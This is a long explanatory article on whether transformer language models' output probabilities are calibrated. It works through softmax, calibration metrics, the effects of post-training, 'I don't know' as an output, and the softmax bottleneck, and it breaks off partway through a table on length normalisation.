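# Calibrated uncertainty and "none of the above" in the output distributions of transformers

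## Tokens, softmax and what calibration means

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current large language models. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A chatbot writes by drawing one token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and running the network again. One question is whether the probabilities can be read as confidence, so that an answer given 90% is right nine times in ten. Another is whether they can ever indicate that none of the available answers is right.

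People want a confidence figure because the text gives little warning of errors. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) describes an early dialogue in which ChatGPT named the peregrine falcon as the fastest marine mammal, switched to the sailfish, and then went back to the falcon. A confidence figure beside each answer would have helped if it reflected how likely the answer was to be correct.

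### From a prompt to probabilities

*Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives the whole computation in under fifty lines of pseudocode. First, a program cuts the prompt into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A common word such as "is" often has its own token, while rarer words consist of segments such as "pre" or "cious". The network looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and adds another vector for the token's position. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier positions into each position, and a small network transforms each position's vector separately.

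What matters for confidence is the vector at the last position after the last layer, the final hidden vector $h$. The model multiplies it by a matrix $W_u$ that has one row per vocabulary token. The product $z = W_u h$ contains one raw score, or logit, for each token. Logits can be negative and have no fixed total, so a function called softmax turns them into positive probabilities that sum to one:

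$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, and $T=1$ gives the model's own probabilities. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and their logits after the prompt "The capital of Australia is" are 2, 1 and 0. At $T=1$ the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the first token has probability 7.39/11.11, or 0.665.

| Token | Logit | $T=0.5$ | $T=1$ | $T=2$ |
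|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
| Sydney | 1 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.307 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.186 |
| Entropy (bits) | | 0.64 | 1.20 | 1.47 |

The last row gives the entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, which measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and it peaks (here at 1.58 bits) when all three tokens are equally likely.

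Temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution without changing the ranking of the tokens. Users typically encounter it as a setting for how varied the generated text should be. Adjusting it changes every probability in the table, although the network itself stays the same. A figure of "87% on Canberra" therefore means little without the temperature.

Most answers run to several tokens. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed with the earlier tokens already in place:

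$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots p(y_n \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{n-1})$$

If the model puts 0.665 on "Canberra" and then 0.9 on a full stop, the answer "Canberra." has probability 0.60. This product shrinks quickly as answers get longer. Ten tokens at 0.9 each multiply to 0.35, even though no single step looked doubtful. Researchers therefore often use the geometric mean, which is the $n$-th root of the product for $n$ tokens and gives 0.9 for the ten-token answer (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*). Published work calls both the product and the geometric mean "the model's confidence", so it is worth checking which one a result uses.

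### Two kinds of uncertainty

A spread-out distribution can have two causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real variety in what may follow. The standard example, which *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) also uses, is a coin toss, because studying the coin further won't reveal how it will land. In text, the sentence "For breakfast I had" can continue with toast, eggs or porridge, and a perfect model would still spread its probability over all of them. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance. Someone who can't remember whether Canberra or Sydney is the capital of Australia may also give each a probability of 50%, but can find the answer in an atlas.

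The probabilities are identical in the two cases, and so is the entropy, at 1 bit. What separates them is how things would change with more knowledge. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the usual way to make that precise:

$$H(y \mid x) = H(y \mid x, \theta) + I(y; \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and we imagine many networks that all fit the training data. The left side is the entropy of their averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions (aleatoric), and the second measures how much the networks disagree (epistemic). If two networks both give 50% to heads, the averaged prediction has 1 bit of entropy, all of it aleatoric. If one network gives 100% to Canberra and the other gives 100% to Sydney, the averaged prediction also has 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic.

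A deployed model, however, is a single network with no others to compare it against, and *Tracing Uncertainty* reports that no tractable estimator of the disagreement term exists at the scale of language models. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the two-way split too crude for language models, though still a useful foundation. The split does help catch the common mistake of reading high entropy as ignorance, when several good wordings can also produce it.

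### Calibration, worked by hand

Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each made with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be right. The definition applies to a whole set of predictions, not to any single one. It also doesn't depend on the cause of the uncertainty. A forecaster who gives 50% confidence to both coin-toss predictions and guesses at half-remembered capital cities is calibrated if half of each turn out right.

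Calibration lets people act on a model's probabilities. Rudner and Toner describe a system that scans eyes for retinal disease. A doctor would treat a 0.1% chance of disease very differently from a 30% chance, but a yes-or-no classifier would label both patients healthy.

To measure calibration, sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Here are 100 invented answers:

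| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.4 | 10 | 0.30 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 40 | 0.90 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.060 |

The last column adds up to 0.10. This is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. A reliability diagram plots the same data, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. This model's points start above it, where the model is underconfident (confidence 0.30, accuracy 0.40), and end well below it, where the model is overconfident (confidence 0.90, accuracy 0.75).

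ECE depends on the bins. Putting all 100 answers into a single bin lowers the error to 0.08, the difference between the average confidence of 0.70 and the overall accuracy of 0.62, because underconfidence in some answers cancels part of the overconfidence in others. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins, while other groups use 10 or smooth the curve instead of binning it. Small differences in ECE between two papers are therefore weak evidence of a difference in calibration.

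### Calibrated but useless

Suppose a second model gives the same 100 answers, each with a confidence of 0.62. All the answers fall into one bin with an accuracy of 0.62, so the ECE is zero. The second model has a lower ECE than the first, but its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to check. Weather forecasters have long known this problem. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the example of predicting Seattle's temperature on Independence Day from the historical record for 4 July. Such a forecast is calibrated by construction, but it often lacks sharpness, the paper's term for how concentrated a forecast is.

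The missing property is discrimination, which is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A constant score gets 0.5, the same as guessing, and a perfect ranking gets 1.

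The 62 right answers and 38 wrong ones in the table above make 2,356 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,188 pairs, and another 640 are tied because both answers are in the same bin. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (1,188 + 320)/2,356, or 0.64, which is modestly better than the 0.5 expected from chance.

AUROC has the opposite limitation, because it depends only on how the confidences rank the answers. Halving every confidence in the table leaves it at 0.64, even though the halved values are badly wrong as probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that AUROC is less useful for deployment than calibration, which seems too strong. Someone with time to check the 20 least confident answers out of 100 needs only the ranking, while someone weighing how bad an error would be against how likely it is needs accurate probabilities.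 Discrimination is also harder to add afterwards. Given some answers of known correctness, it is fairly easy to rescale a miscalibrated score, but no rescaling that keeps the order will improve a bad ranking.

### Why log loss rewards true probabilities

Some measures reflect both calibration and discrimination. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. If every answer in the table has its bin's average confidence, the first model scores 0.234 and the constant model scores 0.236. The scores are close because the first model's overconfidence cancels almost all the benefit of separating right answers from wrong ones. Replacing each stated confidence with the accuracy of its bin improves the first model's score to 0.221.

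A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if any other statement does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Glenn Brier's 1950 search for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game. Scoring by the absolute distance between the stated probability and the outcome is not proper. If an event has a 70% chance and the forecaster states $q$, the expected penalty under this rule is $0.7(1-q) + 0.3q = 0.7 - 0.4q$, which is lowest at $q = 1$, so the forecaster does best by stating 100% instead of 70%.

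Language models learn from a different proper rule, log loss. At each position in the training text, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a certain context continues with "tea" 70% of the time and with "coffee" the other 30%. A model that puts probability $q$ on "tea" has an expected loss of

$$L(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

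Setting the derivative, $-0.7/q + 0.3/(1-q)$, to zero gives $q = 0.7$, where the loss is 0.611. The loss rises to 0.693 at $q = 0.5$, to 0.765 at $q = 0.9$ and to 1.389 at $q = 0.99$, so unwarranted near-certainty greatly increases it. The minimum loss of 0.611 is the entropy of the 70/30 split in nats, and no model can go below it.

Rudner and Toner doubt that this carries over to real networks. They argue that training aims for accurate outputs, not calibrated probabilities, so there is no particular reason to trust a score of 99.9% more than one of 95%, although they grant in a footnote that log loss discourages confident mistakes to some extent. Results from Guo and colleagues support their doubt. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, an old five-layer network had an ECE of 4.85% and a modern 110-layer one had 16.53%, though both were trained with log loss. Once a large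 network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the training loss further just by raising its confidence, but that extra confidence is not justified on new images.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that we should expect better calibration from language models. Suppose a model is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Shifting probability away from its favoured answers on those questions would lower its log loss. If that shift is easy for the network to learn, training should already have found it. They prove that perfect calibration is equivalent to having no such improvement left, but they assume that training finds the easy ones. The assumption is plausible because it doesn't require the model to be optimal overall. However, log loss rewards matching the frequencies in the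 text, such as the 70% for "tea", so it can also reward giving a high probability to a popular falsehood.

### Base models and post-trained models

The log-loss argument applies only to models trained with log loss. Developers train a base model only to predict text. To turn it into an assistant, they add post-training, which may include supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards high-scoring answers. Supervised fine-tuning still uses log loss, but preference training and reinforcement learning generally do not, so they don't push probabilities towards true frequencies. The reward can even push probabilities away from them. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that reward models often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not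 they are correct.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on about 22,000 factual questions. It measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities and calculated expected calibration error (ECE) using 10 bins.

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained |
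|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.097 | 0.378 | 52.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.042 | 0.400 | 45.9% | 37.9% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.018 | 0.262 | 55.3% | 45.6% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.017 | 0.264 | 57.7% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.066 | 0.371 | 51.0% | 43.4% |

Accuracy also fell, which complicates the comparison, but a ten-point fall at unchanged confidence would add only about 0.1 to the ECE, and the increases here run from 0.24 to 0.36. The chat format explains part of the rest, but when Huang and colleagues gave three post-trained models the same kind of bare prompt as the base models, the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many errors at 95% confidence or above. The log-loss argument does not cover geometric means, so the base models' low errors are an empirical finding rather than a consequence of the theory.

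Nakkiran and colleagues compared Mistral-7B at three stages of training, using a confidence measure based on the meaning of sampled answers. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were clearly better calibrated than the version with added preference training. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained one small Qwen model in different ways and similarly found that supervised fine-tuning gave calibrated confidence, while preference training and reinforcement learning gave overconfidence. We would expect these results if calibration depends on the loss function.

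On competition mathematics, however, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) measured an ECE above 0.3 for every model it tested, and further reinforcement learning made their overconfidence worse. The paper calls these "base models", a label that some papers use for any model before reward training, so the result may not apply to models trained on text alone. Still, it suggests that good calibration on trivia questions need not extend to hard problems.

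The calibration of any particular commercial model is probably not published. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures.

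## What a softmax output can and cannot express

Developers may be able to fix poor calibration by changing how they train a model, but a more basic limit comes from the output layer. The probabilities must sum to one, so a model with no relevant knowledge has to spread them over plausible tokens, just as it does when a question has several good answers. A single softmax distribution therefore can't show which of the two cases applies. But a language model can output more than factual answers, which is overlooked in the argument that the architecture has no room for "I don't know" and that a model that writes the phrase is just continuing a learned pattern.

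### The constant that softmax discards

Adding the same constant $c$ to every logit multiplies every exponential by $e^c$, and the factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_i+c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+c}} = \frac{e^c\,e^{z_i}}{e^c\sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_i$$

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so (12, 11, 10) and (−8, −9, −10) give Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne the same probabilities as the earlier (2, 1, 0). If a logit measures the evidence for a token, (12, 11, 10) means strong evidence for all three cities and (−8, −9, −10) means almost none for any of them.

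A fourth outcome, with its logit fixed at 0, brings the lost information back. Its probability is

$$p_{\text{fourth}} = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

| Logits | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Fourth outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.610 | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| (12, 11, 10) | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.000004 |
| (−8, −9, −10) | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.9995 |

Canberra is still 2.7 times as likely as Sydney in every row, but the fourth outcome now has nearly all the probability when all three logits are low.

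A fourth outcome with its logit fixed at 0 is equivalent to one more token in the vocabulary, because in any softmax over four tokens we can subtract a constant from all the logits to make one of them 0 without changing the probabilities. Adding this outcome therefore doesn't require a new kind of output layer, but it does require training data in which the fourth outcome is sometimes the right one. In ordinary text some token always comes next, so log loss would push the fourth outcome's probability towards zero.

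For the same reason, the raw logits of an ordinary model are a doubtful substitute. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves log loss unchanged, so training on log loss does not directly push the overall level of the logits to track evidence. This level is also distinct from the sharpness of the distribution, which depends on the gaps between logits. Some neurons specifically alter that sharpness.

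### The same device inside attention

*Attention Is Off By One* (Miller, 2023) proposes adding the fixed outcome to the softmax inside attention. Attention runs in several parallel units called heads. Each head scores the available positions in the text and applies softmax to the scores. It then uses the results as weights in an average of vectors, which the network adds to the vector at the current position. Because the weights sum to one, a head has to contribute something even when none of it is useful.

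Miller blamed this for a practical problem. Transformers produce a few abnormally large activations, which make the models hard to compress, and researchers at Qualcomm had found more than 97% of them at whitespace and punctuation. Miller's explanation was that heads put their unwanted weight on tokens with little meaning. The proposed fix, "softmax plus one", adds 1 to the denominator:

$$\text{softmax}_1(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

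The added 1 is $e^0$, so it again acts as an outcome with a logit of zero. With scores of −8, −9 and −10, ordinary attention weights still sum to 1, but the new weights sum to 0.0005, so the head adds almost nothing. The algebra is correct, but Miller did not test whether the change removes the large activations.

Miller left the output softmax unchanged, as a reasonable choice until something better comes along. In attention, weights that sum to less than one have an obvious meaning, because the head adds a smaller vector. But at the output, the program has to print something, so a leftover probability of 0.9995 is useless until someone decides what event it represents.

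### One forecast, different coins

Even with a fourth outcome, a single distribution can't distinguish a forecaster's ignorance from variety in the outcomes. For example, one coin is fair, and another always lands the same way, but the forecaster doesn't know which way. The best forecast for a single toss of either coin is a 0.5 probability of heads. The forecasts differ only for more than one toss. With the fair coin, the probability of two heads is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. With the other coin, the second toss always matches the first, so the probability is 0.5 × 1, or 0.5.

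A third coin, intermediate between these two, lands on one side 80% of the time, but the forecaster doesn't know which side. The forecaster's probability of two heads is therefore the average of 0.8² and 0.2², which is 0.34.

| Coin | Heads on one toss | Two heads | Heads again after a first head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Lands on one unknown side 80% of the time | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
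| Always lands on the same unknown side | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The last column suggests testing a language model by giving it one answer to a question and measuring how much its prediction of a second answer changes. Learning that one person had toast for breakfast tells us little about what the next person had, but a reliable answer of "Canberra" should resolve any uncertainty about the capital of Australia.

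### Training on pairs of answers

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method on this idea. Each training example has a prompt and two independent answers, for instance from two human experts, and the model learns to predict both with ordinary log loss. It can see the first answer when it predicts the second, which the paper compares to a student peeking at someone else's work. Seeing the first answer improves the second prediction only if the model was missing information.

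After training, the method needs no outside answer. The user samples an answer $y$ from the model and scores it twice, first in the normal way and then with $y$ already in place as the first answer. Two quantities follow:

$$V(y) = p(y)\,\big[p(y \mid y) - p(y)\big], \qquad C(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y \mid y)}$$

$V$ estimates the squared gap between the model's probability and the true one. For heads on the three coins, $V$ is 0, 0.09 and 0.25. The square roots, 0, 0.3 and 0.5, are the distances from the forecast of 0.5 to the coins' true chances of heads (0.5 for the fair coin, 0.8 or 0.2 for the biased one, and 1 or 0 for the last). Johnson and colleagues prove that $V$ equals the average squared gap for any model calibrated on pairs. $V$ also yields confidence intervals. If such a model gives a group of coins a 50% chance of heads with $V$ at most 0.0005, at least 95% of those coins have a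 true chance within 0.1 of 0.5.

$C$ is a confidence score for a whole answer. The proof shows that $1-C$ is an upper bound on the chance that the true source would never give that answer. For the three coins, the bound is 0, 0.26 and 0.5. The bound of 0.5 is exact for the coin that always lands the same way, because in half the cases that coin never shows heads. The bound of 0.26 is loose for the 80% coin, because that coin can show heads whichever side it favors, so the true chance is 0.

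One of their experiments used small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. A model had to predict what fraction of people chose each label, which required it to separate pictures that people find ambiguous from pictures it had not learned to recognise. The table compares each method's estimate of its own squared error with the actual error. The harder version of the task scrambled the centre of each picture and added extra classes.

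| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated, harder task | Actual, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best pair-trained network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |

Defining epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between networks leaves out the errors that the networks share. The ensemble's eight networks made nearly three times as much error on the harder task, but disagreed no more than on the easier one.

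For text, Johnson and colleagues trained a small transformer (19 million parameters) on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". The target answers were varied true statements, for example that the digit is even or that its name has three letters. Any one of these statements can have a low probability even when the model has learned the digit, so sentence probability is a poor indicator of truth. Among answers with a given $C$, the share of false statements was generally slightly below the limit of $1-C$. Filtering by $C$ removed false statements at least as well as filtering by sentence probability or by grouping answers with the same meaning. However, $C$ reached about 10,000 for a few malformed answers, although it should never exceed 1, so the model was not fully calibrated on pairs.

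The method's main drawback is the data it needs. Ordinary web text seldom contains two independent answers to the same prompt, and a made-up task about digits is very different from general use.

### Asking an existing model twice

*To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) avoids special training by putting earlier answers into the prompt of an existing model. The prompt gives one answer to the question and then repeats the question.

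The first tests repeated a wrong answer in the prompt. For the capital of the UK, the model gave London almost all of the probability it split between London and Paris. London still had about 96% after the prompt repeated 100 times that another answer was Paris. For the national instrument of Ireland, the harp, which is correct, started with 94% against 6% for the uilleann pipes. Repeating the pipes in the prompt quickly drove the harp's share to nearly zero, so the 94% was far less stable than the figure alone suggests. When a question had several right answers, such as "Name a city in the UK", repeating one of them left the others with a fairly large share.

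Their score is the mutual information between successive answers, which is zero when the answers are independent. For two tosses of the coins in the table above, it is 0 bits for the fair coin, 0.10 for the 80% coin and 1 for the coin that always lands the same way. For the last coin, this equals the entropy of a single toss, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic.

Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues prove that the score is a lower bound on how far the model's distribution over answers is from the true one. The proof assumes that true answers don't depend on which answers are already in the prompt. That holds for a question about the capital of the UK, but not for steps in an algorithm, where each answer builds on the last. Because the score is only a lower bound, a high score indicates that the model is far from the truth, but a low score doesn't show that it is close. A model that answers "Sydney"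 whatever the prompt contains scores zero, even when that answer is wrong.

They tested the mutual-information score on Gemini 1.0 Pro as a rule for when to abstain. On two sets of trivia questions, most with one right answer, it did about as well as semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. Both beat the probability of the model's top answer. They then mixed 842 trivia questions with 842 requests of the form "Name a type of ...", which have many right answers. On the questions where the model's answers varied most, a threshold on semantic entropy made the system abstain almost every time, although the model was nearly always right. The mutual-information rule let it answer many of these questions with few mistakes.

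That advantage is expected, but the researchers designed the test to show it by keeping only the open-ended requests on which the model's answers varied a lot. On ordinary trivia, asking twice did no better than semantic entropy.

Neither score helps when a model repeats the same wrong answer. Catching this error requires information from outside the model. MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* describes a method that compares a model's response with the responses of similar models. This comparison, combined with a measure of the model's own consistency, identified unreliable answers better than other measures across 10 tasks. The photograph experiment suggests that this method is limited too, because models with similar training data may share an error.

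What counts as ignorance also depends on what further information is available. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) defines epistemic uncertainty as whatever some available experiment could reduce, and points out that even a coin toss becomes more predictable to someone who knows the coin's full physical state. Suppose someone asks "When did the war end?" and different experts assume different wars. Training on pairs would count the spread of answers as real variety, because one expert's choice of war doesn't affect another's, but asking the user which war they meant would remove it. A second answer therefore measures one kind of missing information, and a chatbot that can ask for clarification or look things up has other kinds to consider.

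### The outcomes include "I don't know"

A language model's outcomes are strings of tokens, unlike the cities and coin tosses in the earlier examples. Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues define a language model as a probability distribution over finite text sequences, and Johnson and colleagues likewise allow a response to be any sequence of tokens. These sequences include "I don't know" and "None of these". The probabilities must sum to one over all strings, but they need not sum to one over the factual answers.

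Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the next-token probabilities are 0.25 for "Canberra", 0.10 for "Sydney", 0.60 for "I" and 0.05 for everything else. If "don't" follows "I" with probability 0.9, and "know" follows "I don't" with probability 0.95, the string "I don't know" has probability 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.51. The token "I" can serve as the "none of the above" outcome because weak evidence for every city lowers the cities' logits relative to the logit of "I". Softmax discards the common level of the logits but keeps that difference.

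The architecture therefore allows a model to output "I don't know". It is a weak objection that the phrase is a learned pattern, since "Canberra" is one too. To be useful, the phrase must become more probable when the model is likely to be wrong, and the architecture neither guarantees nor prevents that.

Training on text alone gives little reason to expect a model to output "I don't know" when its answer would be wrong. Log loss rewards a model for matching how often the phrase follows similar text. Quiz books print an answer after every question, and people who can't answer a forum question mostly don't reply, so the phrase is rare in both. When writers do admit ignorance, they are describing their own knowledge, not the model's. Tying the phrase to the model's errors requires examples chosen according to what that model gets wrong, whether the output is an ordinary sentence or a special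 "don't know" token.

"None of these" is a claim about the listed answers that can be right or wrong, so its probability can be calibrated like that of any other answer.

"I don't know" is a decision to abstain, so its ideal probability depends on how confident users want a model to be before it answers. Suppose a model's best answer has a 70% chance of being right. If users want an answer whenever that chance is above 50%, the ideal probability of "I don't know" is 0. If they want one only above 80%, the ideal probability is 1. Neither equals the 30% chance that the answer is wrong, so the probability of "I don't know" is not the probability of error.

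### The softmax bottleneck

One real limit on which distributions the output layer can produce is the size of the hidden vector $h$. Its $d$ entries determine every logit, and $d$ is usually far smaller than the number of tokens in the vocabulary. In one model that Godey and Artzi (2026) trained for *Lost in Backpropagation*, 4,096 entries determine the logits of 49,152 tokens.

Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, illustrate this with a toy model that has three tokens and a hidden vector of just one number. In their example the rows of the output matrix $W_u$ are 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29. Working out the softmax for different values of $h$ gives:

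| $h$ | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.068 | 0.014 | 0.918 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.166 | 0.822 | 0.012 |

A large positive $h$ favours token 2 and a large negative one favours token 3. Token 1 is always between them, and no value of $h$ lifts its probability above 0.34. If the true probability of token 1 is 0.6 in some context, this model can't express that probability, however long it trains.

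*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang et al., 2017) gives a general limit on what a softmax output can express. The log-probabilities for many contexts form a table with one column per context. The table's rank is the number of independent patterns needed to build all its columns. A model's table has rank at most $d+1$, where $d$ is the dimension of the hidden vector and the extra 1 comes from the normalising constant in softmax. If the true table has a higher rank, the model must get at least one context wrong. Yang and colleagues suspected that the true table for natural language has a high rank.

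Recent evidence suggests that the restriction rarely matters for the top answers. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) counted which tokens followed a sample of contexts in the training data, then looked for the closest approximation by a table of limited rank. That approximation fitted the data far better than even the largest trained models did, so most of the models' error had some other cause. It is still unclear whether this holds for larger samples. A small sample is easy to fit because a table with $n$ columns can't have a rank above $n$.

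In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) ask how many of the top tokens can have accurate probabilities at once, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary. Their bounds show that even a random output matrix allows this for a fairly large number of tokens, and experiments on random and trained matrices support the bounds. They also derive a maximum for any trained matrix. Some maximum must exist because the $d$ entries of a hidden vector can't independently set more than $d$ probabilities. A hidden vector with thousands of entries should be more than enough for a question with a handful of plausible answers and an "I don't know".

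Godey and Artzi prove that two hidden dimensions are enough to make any token the most likely one, whatever the size of the vocabulary. For example, suppose the tokens' vectors are spaced evenly around a circle. Pointing $h$ at a token's vector gives that token the highest logit, and lengthening $h$ raises its probability as close to 1 as we like.

The errors can then fall on the unlikely tokens. Finlayson and colleagues show how such errors limit what we can infer from a small probability. If a model never underestimates a log-probability by more than $\delta$, it never overestimates a probability by more than $1-e^{-\delta}$. With $\delta = 0.1$, the limit is 0.095. A token at 0.60 then has a true probability of at least 0.505, while a token at 0.01 might have a true probability of zero. This kind of error therefore makes a probability of 0.1% on a rare alternative much less reliable than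 a probability of 60% on an answer.

Their result also helps explain why many text generators drop all tokens below some probability threshold before sampling. Dropping these tokens can also remove abstentions. If the threshold is 5% and the "I" of "I don't know" has a probability of 4%, the user will never see the phrase.

Researchers still disagree about how much the bottleneck matters. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes it as a partial limit on what models can express in practice. Godey and Artzi think it does more harm during training. The training signal starts as one correction per token in the vocabulary and must pass back through the same narrow layer to reach the rest of the network. In five model families, they found that this step removed 95–99% of the signal, measured by its size.

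To separate this from the limit on expression, they invented a language in which every sequence is one repeated symbol. A transformer can express it almost perfectly at any vocabulary size. They trained one with 576 hidden dimensions on vocabularies of up to 131,072 symbols, and learning got harder as the vocabulary grew. With the largest vocabularies, no learning rate they tried worked properly, and the model mixed wrong symbols into its sequences.

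## Choosing the event: a token, a wording or a meaning

A language model assigns probabilities to strings of tokens, but users usually want the probability that a claim is true. These probabilities can differ greatly, because a true sentence may contain very unlikely words, and a correct answer can lose probability because it is long or has many synonyms.

### Many words or one fact

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, imagine two sentences in which a model gave one word a probability of 5%. In "Sweden has beautiful lakes", the word is "lakes", and the other 95% may be on words such as "landscapes", "cities" and "people", none of which contradicts the claim. In "Vänern is the largest lake in the country of Finland", the word is "Finland". Only "Sweden" is correct there, so the 5% is a warning of a factual error. A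 program that highlighted every unlikely word would flag both sentences.

*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) separates uncertainty about which claim to make next, how to word it, and what the fact is. Only uncertainty about the fact suggests an error. Suppose a model writing a biography has reached "She studied" and gives 0.20 to "painting", 0.10 to "acting", 0.10 to "sculpture" and 0.60 to words that start a different kind of claim, such as where she studied. "Painting" has a probability of 0.20 overall, but 0.20/0.40, or 0.50, if we know that the next word names a subject. The paper's score, claim-conditioned probability, aims to leave out the choice of claim in this way, along with the choice between synonyms.

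Another approach adjusts a word's probability for the number of competing words. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested the word "airplane" in a small model, SmolLM2-135M. Its probability was 0.0055 after "A computer is not an" and 0.00003 after "A computer is an". Both figures look negligible, although "A computer is not an airplane" is true. The paper multiplies the word's odds, $p/(1-p)$, by the effective number of plausible next words, which was about 53 in the first context and 61 in the second. It reports adjusted values of 0.58 and 0.001. Multiplying the odds by 53 and 61 and converting back to probabilities gives 0.23 and 0.002 instead, but the first value is still much larger than the second.

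The adjusted figure estimates the probability that a word is an acceptable continuation, not that it comes next. It doesn't distinguish between cases where many words are acceptable and cases where the model doesn't know which word is right. If a model doesn't know the country in the Vänern sentence and spreads its probability evenly over 20 countries, "Finland" gets 5%, and multiplying its odds by 20 raises that to about 51%.

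### Longer answers and length normalisation

The probability of a whole answer shrinks with its length, so a program that picks the most probable answer from a list tends to favour short ones. When Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B sort texts from a Yahoo dataset by topic, it heavily over-predicted short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" (*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*).

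The usual remedy, length normalisation, is to use the geometric mean instead of the product. (Perplexity, another common score, is one divided by this mean.) With length normalisation, Llama over-predicted "Business & Finance" instead. Some invented numbers show how this can happen:

| Label | Token probabilities | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Business & Finance | 0.10, 0.90, 0.99 | 0.089 | 0.447 |

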